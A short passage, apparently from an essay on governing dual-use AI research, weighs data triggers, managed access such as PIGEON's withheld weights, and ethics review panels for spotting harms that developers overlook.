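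Data triggers would work poorly for systems trained on ordinary street photographs, which are harmless individually and available in huge numbers, and for programs that learn by self-play, which make their own data. Managed access would work better. PIGEON's developers came close to it when they published the code but withheld the weights.

Somebody would still have to write a list for each field, probably only after a scare. A general question, such as whether a model could help someone harm people who never agreed to take part, would cover every field. But it relies on the developer to imagine the harm, and the makers of the drug-discovery software did not. A panel such as Stanford's Ethics and Society Review could suggest what a developer has missed, but that panel reads only grant applications, so it would not have seen a class project like PIGEON.
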